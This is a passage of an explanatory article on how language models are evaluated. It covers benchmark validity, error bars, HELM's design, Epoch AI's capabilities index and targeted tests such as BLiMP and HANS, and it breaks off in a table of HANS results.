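# Targeted Tests and Broad Benchmark Suites for Language Models: What Each Can Show and When to Use Which

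## What a test of a language model can and cannot show

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. Developers train most models further to follow instructions, so that a user can enter a question or some broken code and get a usable reply. The same model may translate, do arithmetic, write software and look things up on the web. Because developers didn't program these skills in one at a time, and nobody can yet list them by reading the model's code, the people who build and buy language models find out what a model can do mostly by testing it.

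Most of the tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and evaluators use it to stand for some ability or quality of a model. GSM8K is a good example because it is simple and very widely used. To build it, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had human writers produce about 8,500 school word problems and kept about 1,000 of them for testing. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person eats (six). The problems take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all, but the language models of 2021 could not. By the time Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined GSM8K in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*,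 leading models were scoring about 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting their scores on it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the phenomenon evaluators want to know about, the task the model performs and the metric used to score it. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning (in practice, arithmetic), the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is exact match, which checks only whether the final number equals the one in the answer key and gives no credit for working. People who quote a GSM8K score are usually talking about mathematical reasoning, but the score measures exact-match accuracy on word problems, which other abilities also affect. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the main difficulty to interpreting the question as well as reasoning through the steps, so a model can lose marks by misreading. Their models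 also made calculation errors so often that the researchers gave them a calculator, and scores with and without it come from somewhat different tests.

A capability, in the sense that matters for most decisions, is what a model can do across a range of tasks. Evaluators infer it from scores because they can't observe it directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

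Evaluators have tried to do better in two ways. Some run a broad suite, a collection of benchmarks covering many tasks, on many models under the same conditions. A well-known example is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Others build a targeted test, which isolates one capability and holds other demands constant. Some targeted tests are also designed to test the mechanism, meaning the computation by which a model gets from input to answer. Their designers worry about shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on the test but fail in cases where the intended mechanism would succeed.

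### Four claims from one score

Suppose model A answers 85 out of 100 school word problems correctly and model B answers 75. Someone could use A's score to support at least four different claims:

- A beats B on this test.
- A has a certain ability, such as multi-step arithmetic reasoning.
- A uses a certain mechanism; it works through the steps, say, and does not recall a similar problem from its training text.
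- A will do well at a certain job, such as filling in tax forms.

The score alone establishes none of these, including the ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the general reason. It treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument whose scores must be combined with assumptions to support an inference, written as *scores ∧ assumptions → inference*, where ∧ means "and". Wider inferences need more assumptions. If one step fails, the whole inference can fail even if the other steps hold, just as a bridge can fall when one span gives way. The paper borrows this comparison from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing.

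**Beating another model.** The ranking needs the fewest assumptions, but it does need an allowance for luck. A hundred word problems are a sample of all the word problems someone might have written, and another hundred would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the size of this wobble when every item counts as simply right or wrong:

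SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Here s is the share of items the model got right and n is the number of items. SE, the standard error, is roughly how far the score is likely to be from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a model that scores 80% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 72% to 88%. With 1,000 items, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

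A's ten-point lead now looks less secure. The standard error is 3.6 points for A's score and 4.3 for B's. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the lead would be the square root of the sum of the squares, or 5.6 points, and the interval would run from about −1 to 21, so B might be just as good. But the models answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores item by item and working from the differences. If the two models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the lead falls to 4.0 points and the interval narrows to about 2 to 18, which puts A ahead.

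The margin of error should be wider when test questions come in related groups. The MGSM benchmark has 2,500 questions, but these are only 250 school maths problems, each in several languages. When Miller accounted for the grouping, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

How much of this matters depends on how broad the claim is. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

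To conclude from a test score that a model has an ability, evaluators need grounds for thinking that the items represent the ability well, that the model did not see them in training, and that other sensible tests of the ability would have given similar results. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows that stronger claims need more evidence. For example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately is reasonable evidence that a system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert. Claiming expert-level reasoning requires other evidence.

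A small change in a claim can change whether the evidence is good enough to support it. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs for image-recognition systems. When researchers built a new test set by the original procedure, the systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores were therefore good evidence of which system was better, but too high to be used as estimates of the systems' accuracy on pictures of that sort.

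**Using a mechanism.** A score on final answers doesn't measure how the model reached them. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to grade solutions, labelling a solution correct if its last number was correct, and they note that some of these solutions reach the number by flawed reasoning. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because two models that compute differently but agree on every item will have identical scores however long the test is. Evaluators need to either use items on which the rival mechanisms would give different answers or examine the computation itself, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) does with small models that write database queries.

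Researchers disagree about whether claims about a model's abilities should wait for claims about its mechanisms. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks this demands too much for language models, since research on their internals has mainly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben prefers an account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, in which an ability gets its meaning from a web of expected relations to other abilities and to tests (the "nomological network" of the title). For example, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be independent of emotional intelligence. This difference in theory seems to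 cause part of the disagreement over narrow and broad testing, because someone who follows Borsboom will want to look inside a model before crediting it with reasoning, while someone who follows Cronbach and Meehl will want its scores on many other tests.

**Doing a job.** In Freiesleben's example, a firm that picks a model for tax forms because of its reasoning score should first check that reasoning scores correlate strongly with the skill the forms require. The firm would still have to justify its decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the rule for acting on scores must reflect what the user values, be fair across subgroups and have no bad effects on the wider system. These are partly questions of value, which adding test items cannot settle. Even NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces a 2026 draft guide to running benchmarks well, warns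 that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

### Passing without the capability, and failing with it

A model can pass a test without having the capability the test is meant to measure. One of the clearest examples comes from SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Habibi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Gururangan and colleagues in which a program given only the second sentences reached 67% accuracy, compared with about 33% for blind guessing. The program never received the first sentence, so it couldn't have been judging what follows from it. It relied on patterns that the item writers had left in their wording. This is a shortcut in the strict sense, because the rule would fail on sentences without those patterns.

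Memorization, like a shortcut, can let a model score well without the capability a test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues report that models scored significantly lower on new questions similar to GSM8K's, which they take as a likely sign that the training text included GSM8K material. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes models that did well on established language-understanding benchmarks but struggled with tasks in invented languages. It favours the explanation that at least some of the older benchmarks never required the capability they were named for. That may be right, but tasks in invented languages also require other skills, and a model could fail for lack of those.

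The opposite error occurs when a model has the capability but fails the test. SVAMP, another set of school word problems, has an item about 14 bags with an equal number of cookies in each, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. It asks how many bags of cookies there are. The question states that there are 14, but the answer key says 2, the number of cookies in each bag, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Vendrow and colleagues found this item by giving questions from fifteen benchmarks to several models and checking by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They estimated that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K are faulty, while Cobbe and colleagues had estimated less than 2%. One of the faulty questions contradicts itself by giving the number of cow stalls as ten at the start and twenty by the end.

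Leading models scored about 95%, and their remaining errors included genuine failures that the faulty questions had hidden. After Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected those questions, no model they tested got a perfect score on most of the fifteen benchmarks. When asked about a person who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", most of the models of January 2025 failed to identify "it" as the coffee.

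A model can also fail a test because of how evaluators run it. In the GSM8K experiments, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out its working, but 5.2% when trained to give the answer straight away. An evaluator who tested only the second version would have underestimated what a model of that size could do. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that go into bringing out a model's best performance.

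### Construct validity, and how often benchmark makers check it

Psychologists and educational testers dealt with these errors long before language models existed. They use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. It has several forms. Content validity means that the items cover all the important parts of the ability. Convergent validity means that scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability. Discriminant validity means that scores do not simply follow scores on tests of abilities that should be separate. Predictive validity means that scores forecast later results, such as job performance. If GSM8K scores rose and fell with reading-comprehension scores and had little to do with scores on other arithmetic tests, we would have good reason to doubt that GSM8K measures arithmetic reasoning, however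 sensible its items looked.

Bean and colleagues studied how much of this checking benchmark makers do. They started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. A language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims.

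| What the article did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Treated the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The last figure is the most surprising, because the standard error takes one line of arithmetic and even the claim that A beats B depends on it. The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because 47.8% of the definitions concerned phenomena whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". Claims about jobs have even less support, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks and 31.2% of the articles included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

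These shares describe what articles reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its makers never argued that it was. The shares are also somewhat imprecise. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when two people coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are influential. Still, the 16% would be low even if it were off by a few points.

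Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they doubt that the result can be extended to "logical reasoning". They also advise benchmark makers to measure the parts of a composite ability separately and to control for unrelated demands. Following that advice fully would lead towards targeted tests. But a person choosing one model for a hundred different uses can hardly commission a hundred targeted tests, and for many of those uses nobody could say what the right mechanism would be. Habibi and colleagues find a similar limit in their own method, which checks a model's internal computation against explicit rules. Because such rules become hard to write for complex tasks, they conclude that the method "suits targeted capability assessment more than holistic evaluation". That leaves open whether targeted tests should be used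 for specific capabilities and broad suites for overall evaluation, and how far each can be trusted in that role.

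## The case for broad benchmark suites

A broad suite is useful to someone who must choose one model for a hundred different uses. Developers can test a chess program by having it play chess, but a language model accepts any request that someone can type. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin, which few test designers would have thought to include. Because users can combine tasks like this, each new skill adds many new uses, and a test of one skill covers very little of what people will ask for.

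A narrow test also gives no information about qualities it doesn't measure. A firm that picks the most accurate model for answering customers' questions may learn only later that the model is slow, or that its accuracy drops sharply when customers make typos. Finally, scores can be used to rank models fairly only if the models were run on the same tests under the same conditions, and for years most of them were not.

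*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022, makes this case most fully. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) checked which datasets developers had used to test more than 40 language models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test datasets in common. Even when two models had been tested on the same benchmark, the conditions varied, which can change scores greatly. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Meta's model OPT scored 79.1% when the researchers put each possible answer in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when they listed all the answers together. A model with a published score of 60% would look much worse than OPT under the first format and much better under the second.

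The models in HELM, and therefore its scores, are long out of date. The best of those models solved 52.1% of GSM8K's word problems, far fewer than the leading models of 2025. HELM's design is still worth studying because its makers explained nearly every choice they made.

### How HELM's makers built it

Most earlier suites were collections of datasets, with accuracy reported for each. Liang and colleagues started instead with a list of what someone might want to test. They defined a scenario as a combination of a task, a domain and a language, where the domain covers what kind of text it is, who wrote it and when. Answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English is one scenario. They drew the tasks from the subject areas of a leading conference on language processing. They also drew about thirty qualities that a good system should have, from accuracy to privacy and creativity,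 from the topics of AI conferences.

They then shortened both lists. They kept the tasks that users encounter directly and that an English-language text model could attempt, and the qualities they could measure without looking inside the model or knowing how its developer had trained it. Limiting the qualities this way let them test commercial models, but it also ruled out studying how the models work internally.

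The researchers chose 16 core scenarios: nine for question answering, two for searching text, two for summarization, and one each for sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and miscellaneous classification. They scored models on these scenarios using seven kinds of metric.

| Metric | What HELM measured |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answer was right, or how closely it matched a reference answer |
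| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities fitted its results, so that about 70% of answers with a probability of 0.7 were right |
| Robustness | The worst result across altered versions of an item, for example with misspellings |
| Fairness | The worst result when the dialect, or the race or gender of people in the text, changed, plus gaps between groups where the data allowed |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentioned social groups or linked them to stereotypes |
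| Toxicity | How often an automatic detector flagged the model's text |
| Efficiency | The computing time and, where known, the energy that the model needed |

Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of 16 scenarios with seven metrics. Eight of the 14 missing pairs are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests, where the model writes no text to examine. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarization tests. One difficulty with those tests is that there is no general rule for how altering a long article should change its ideal summary.

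The researchers ran 30 models from 12 organizations. Prompts with worked examples normally had five, the same for every model, and the researchers repeated each test three times with different examples. They used at most 1,000 items per test. They concede that, with so few items and repeats, some of the differences they report may not be statistically significant.

Before HELM, the average model had published results, under any conditions, on 17.9% of the core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models explain the rest. This took 4,939 runs and about 17.4 million queries, with $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time (time on the specialized chips that run AI models) for the open ones. Few people choosing a model could spend that much, which is a practical reason for one organization to run a suite and publish everything.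 HELM did this, down to the individual prompts and replies.

However, testing models under identical conditions is not always fair. The developers of T0++ designed it for prompts without worked examples, but HELM's prompts included five. Liang and colleagues also found that the way of presenting multiple-choice questions that produced the highest accuracy differed from model to model. Any common format will therefore suit some models better than others. The researchers describe this as a fundamental problem for standardization and do not claim to have solved it.

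### What an accuracy score would miss

The clearest argument for reporting seven metrics instead of accuracy alone comes from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate of the 30 models on it, at 72.6%. When the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding common misspellings or changing capitalization, and counted the worst result for each question, its score fell to 38.9%.

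This was an unusual case. Across HELM as a whole, more accurate models also tended strongly to be more robust and fairer, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would usually have chosen well on those metrics too. Calibration was less predictable. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, which tests basic science facts, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag. Both are multiple-choice tests of common-sense knowledge, so this difference would have been hard to predict without measuring calibration on each.

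Covering many tasks also exposed weak spots. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, but it scored 40.8% on one of the 11 practical classification tasks in RAFT, which was to sort research papers by whether they should pass a screening stage. Several other models scored exactly 97.5% on that task. The identical high scores are a little suspicious, because those models may have given every paper the same label in a test where most papers had that label. If so, text-davinci-002 was perhaps the only one sorting the papers. A broad suite is good for finding such oddities, but explaining them takes a closer look at the answers or a different test.

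### The targeted tests inside HELM

HELM supplements its broad suite with seven targeted evaluations, on language, knowledge, reasoning, memorization of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxicity. These use 26 further scenarios, including GSM8K for reasoning. To test knowledge, HELM uses unfinished sentences based on facts from the database Wikidata, such as "The capital of France is", which a model can complete with very little reading or reasoning. One of the reasoning tasks gives the model a long string of three types of brackets, with the last few closing brackets missing. The model has to supply them in the right order, which requires keeping track of the open brackets but no knowledge of the world.

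Liang and colleagues kept these tests apart from the core because they serve a different purpose. The core scenarios resemble things people use models for, so scores on them indicate practical usefulness. Those scores are less informative about the underlying skills, since answering a question about a film script takes language, knowledge and reasoning all at once. The targeted tests isolate particular skills and risks. The researchers thought separate results would be easier to understand than a combined average, which would give a bracket puzzle as much weight as a search task.

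HELM's targeted tests sometimes gave different results from its core scenarios. Models seldom produced toxic text on the core scenarios, but all of them were much more likely to do so when the prompt was toxic. TNLG v2 and an Anthropic model about a tenth of its size had very similar accuracy on most scenarios, but on the Wikidata facts TNLG v2 scored 34.3% and the Anthropic model 22.3%. This gap fits the hypothesis that larger models retain more facts. HELM is evidence for broad testing, but its makers also thought that a broad suite needed narrow tests alongside it.

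### Turning a table of scores into a ranking

A table with 98 entries for each model is hard to act on, so HELM condensed it into a mean win rate for each metric. A model's win rate for accuracy is the percentage of its comparisons with other models, across all scenarios, in which it is more accurate. Text-davinci-002 had an accuracy win rate above 90%.

This method avoids putting very different scores on one scale, but adding a model can change how two others rank against each other. Suppose A beats B on one scenario and B beats A on another. Each wins one of two comparisons, so they tie at 50%. Now add a third model, C, which comes last on the first scenario and lands between B and A on the second. A has now won two of its four comparisons and B three of four, so B leads by 75% to 50%, although neither model's scores have changed.

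| Model | Place on scenario 1 | Place on scenario 2 | Comparisons won | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1 of 4 | 25% |

B is now well ahead of A, although neither model has changed or received new scores. The win rate also ignores margins, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40.

A plain average does not have these problems. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry report mean scores in *HELM Arabic*, a later leaderboard of seven Arabic-language benchmarks, and adding a model does not change the other models' scores. But averages have their own bias, because benchmarks with widely spread scores affect the ranking more than those with similar scores. Liang and colleagues doubted that any single formula could suit every user and left the question to later work. They still thought single numbers were useful,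 as GDP and calorie counts are, despite everything they leave out.

### Joining benchmarks that different models took

Win rates and averages work best when every model has taken every test. This becomes impractical over several years, because the models of 2021 would have scored about zero on the hardest benchmarks of 2026, and GSM8K no longer distinguishes well between current models. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, tries to address this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method, which resembles one that educational testers use to compare students who took different exams.

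The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. It also gives each benchmark a slope, α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where e is about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score rises towards 100% as capability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero in the other direction. The slope determines how fast this happens. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is thus better at separating models of nearly equal capability, and WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

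The formula can link models that have no test in common, as a made-up example shows. An easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1, and an old model scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Its capability therefore equals the easy benchmark's difficulty and is about 20 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is about 20 points more difficult. A new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 50%. Its capability is therefore about 20 points above the old model's, and it should score about 88% on the easy benchmark. Because the old model took both tests, the new model can also be compared with models that took only the easy one.

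The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 there would have been if every model had taken every benchmark. HELM had dealt with a similar share of missing scores by running the missing tests, whereas the ECI infers what the scores would have been.

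Only the gaps between C and D matter, so the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a score and a range. In a mid-2026 table, Epoch AI's estimates were 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro (range 158.4 to 170.3) and 161.0 for Claude Fable 5 (range 158.2 to 169.2). The ranges overlap so much that there is no good reason to rank one model above the other.

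Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, according to its *Included benchmarks*. It also corrects for known faults in a benchmark, such as the errors found in 43% of the problems in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, such as more or less time spent on reasoning, Epoch AI takes the highest. The ECI is meant to reflect the best that each model can do, unlike HELM, which held the conditions fixed.

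The index's largest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this is not true and that they assumed it for simplicity. Their formula predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but there were exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. For anyone choosing a model to repair software in late 2025, SWE-bench scores would have been a better guide than the index. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialized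 model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

The index also depends on scores from different sources being comparable. Some come from Epoch AI's own tests, some from other organizations' leaderboards and some from the developers. Ho and colleagues note that the outside results generally do not use the same software setup for every model, a problem HELM was designed to remove. Developers may also publish only their flattering results or optimize their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes the results of its own tests whatever the outcome, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but does not stop developers from optimizing for the benchmarks.

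Epoch AI also assumes that the ECI scale is linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes this kind of reading. It argues that the ECI's roughly straight line and the exponential curve of another popular measure, the length of task that a model can complete, are essentially the same picture with a different vertical scale, and that neither really measures capability. The objection seems right about distances, because one could stretch the top of the ECI scale, change the formula to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The models would stay in the same order, but the two ten-point jumps would no longer be equal.

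Even so, combining benchmarks seems to add information. Ho and colleagues tested how well the index predicted the length of software tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. The index explained 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale), while the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A few single benchmarks did better than the index, but on at most 13 models each. This check would be harder to repeat fairly today because the index now includes METR's results.

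### Broad coverage can be thin

The most obvious objection to a broad suite is that it may cover any given task thinly. HELM tested sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, on IMDB alone, a set of film reviews. Its makers had the engineering time for only one sentiment dataset, and they chose IMDB because it came with altered reviews for testing robustness. IMDB counts reviews rated four or less out of ten as negative and seven or more as positive, and it leaves out the lukewarm ones in between. A hospital that wants to sort patients' comments, many of them lukewarm, would learn rather little from the result, and might not notice because HELM lists the task simply as "sentiment analysis".

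Adding datasets has limited benefit because, as Burden points out, the number of test items needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. With 20 tasks, 20 domains and 20 languages, there are 8,000 combinations, and 20 levels of difficulty raise that to 160,000. HELM aims to cover a range of tasks, a range of domains and several varieties of English separately, rather than in combination. The HELM paper acknowledges that this could miss important interactions, such as how well models detect toxicity in text by members of marginalized groups.

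Burden concludes that evaluators should measure underlying capabilities and use them to predict performance on untested tasks. Knowing that a system can reliably solve mazes up to a certain size is more useful than knowing that it solved 80% of some collection of mazes, since the collection may have been easy. This is a serious alternative, but Burden admits it is harder to carry out, because it requires a detailed understanding of the capability and of what makes each item difficult.

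Defenders of HELM reply that every suite is incomplete and a good one makes its gaps visible. Because Liang and colleagues wrote down the possible scenarios and metrics before choosing among them, they could list what was missing, including medical, financial, educational and customer-service text, most languages other than English, users' experience of the model, and planning. A hospital that read this list would know to run its own test. Narrow tests and loose collections of datasets seldom come with such a list.

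The reply is a good answer to the charge that broad suites mislead, if people read the list, but it does not improve the coverage. The list is also only as complete as the catalogue of tasks behind it, which came from the interests of researchers at conferences. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue did not include writing advertising copy, although companies were already selling language models for that use, and that nobody can list all the uses of a technology before seeing what it can do.

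### The broad indices in use now

A year after the original HELM, its makers released a lighter version for general capabilities, described in *HELM Lite* by Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), and they later added more specialized leaderboards. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers still maintain the software, and the code and old results remain available, but the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Some tests may stop working as companies withdraw models or change their APIs.

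A suite needs this kind of upkeep even when its design is sound. In June 2026 Mai and colleagues corrected a fault in HELM Arabic that had left the passage out of some reading-comprehension questions in two of the seven benchmarks. Every model had received the same incomplete questions, and the correction changed some scores slightly.

People who want a current overall comparison now mostly have to look elsewhere. The ECI covers 264 models and draws on 59 benchmarks. Another widely quoted figure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations, mainly of English text, in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter. The company chooses these weights itself, whereas the ECI's formula estimates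 from the data how much each benchmark reveals about a model. A user who needs a model only for coding may reasonably want different weights from those in the Intelligence Index.

The benchmarks in the Intelligence Index also change quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GDPval-AA v2 a 20% weight in version 4.1, the largest of any benchmark. By early November, when Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* recorded scores for version 5.0, the company had moved to the new four-part structure. GDPval-AA is not among the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, and only four of the June benchmarks remain in some form. Replacing outdated tests keeps the index useful for comparing the latest models, but June and December totals come from largely different tests, so the difference between them cannot show how much a model has improved.

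## The case for narrow tests built from controlled inputs

A model can reach a high average, on one benchmark or on fifty, in more than one way. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a language model to tell fake Urdu news articles from real ones. On other articles from the same collection, the model's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, was 0.929 out of 1. But the fake articles in that collection averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, so a rule that called every long article fake would also have done well. Haroon then tested the model on a second collection, in which both kinds of article averaged about 160 to 170 words. The model called 99.7% of these articles fake, although half were real. The collections also differ in subject matter, which may have contributed, but length seems the most likely cause.

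Testing on more articles from the first collection would not have exposed the problem. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using a simplified account of learning in which a model adopts the shortest rule that fits its training data. If that rule is a shortcut rather than the intended rule, the model will still be accurate on new items from the same source, given enough data. For example, a model that learns from written-out calculations might copy a number from an earlier step because that number always equalled the final answer in training. The researchers prove that such a model can be perfect on whole calculations of the familiar kind and still fail when it gets one part of the problem alone. Real training is more complicated, but Haroon's result looks like the same kind of failure.

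Designers of narrow tests therefore look for inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, and they keep everything else the same. This method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on commercial models, whereas interventions on activations require access to the model's internals.

### Minimal pairs

Linguists call two expressions that differ in one respect a "minimal pair". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 minimal pairs of English sentences, each with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A program generated 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical contrasts, using templates written by linguists. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

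A sentence's probability alone is a poor measure of whether it is grammatical, because length and rare words also lower it. Warstadt and colleagues therefore made the two sentences in each pair equal in length and let them differ in at most one vocabulary item. The templates sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the ungrammatical partner was just as odd. The test includes no instructions, so misread instructions can't affect the score. But evaluators need the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

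GPT-2, the best model in the 2019 BLiMP experiments, scored 81.5% overall, against 50% for guessing and 88.6% for individual people. It scored 99.6% on matching words like "themselves" to the right noun, but 70.6% on "island effects", which are limits on how English speakers can form questions and similar sentences. The overall score doesn't show this difference, which is why HELM includes BLiMP among its targeted tests.

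*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. The pairing controls for the implausibility but not for the lack of variety. A thousand pairs from one template, a bit like MGSM's translations of the same maths problem, give less information than a thousand unrelated pairs would.

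### HANS and three suspected shortcuts

BLiMP's designers wanted to know which parts of grammar a model had learned. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were passing an existing test by using three simple rules. The task was the same as in SNLI, deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, and the models were trained on MNLI, a similar collection with more varied text.

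| Suspected rule | The model answers "it follows" if | Example where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Every word of the second sentence is in the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

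Training on MNLI did little to steer models away from these rules. Its training set had 2,158 items that supported the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, so a model using the rule would have been right on 89% of them. Even the 261 exceptions were weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, and a model could have handled those with another simple rule about the word "not".

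McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS to test this suspicion. For each rule, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, for 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, to avoid sentences like "The book read the student" that a model could reject just because they are absurd. Where an item depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

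They then tested four models trained on MNLI. The HANS scores below are averages over the three rules, and guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI test | HANS items where the rule is right | HANS items where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% |

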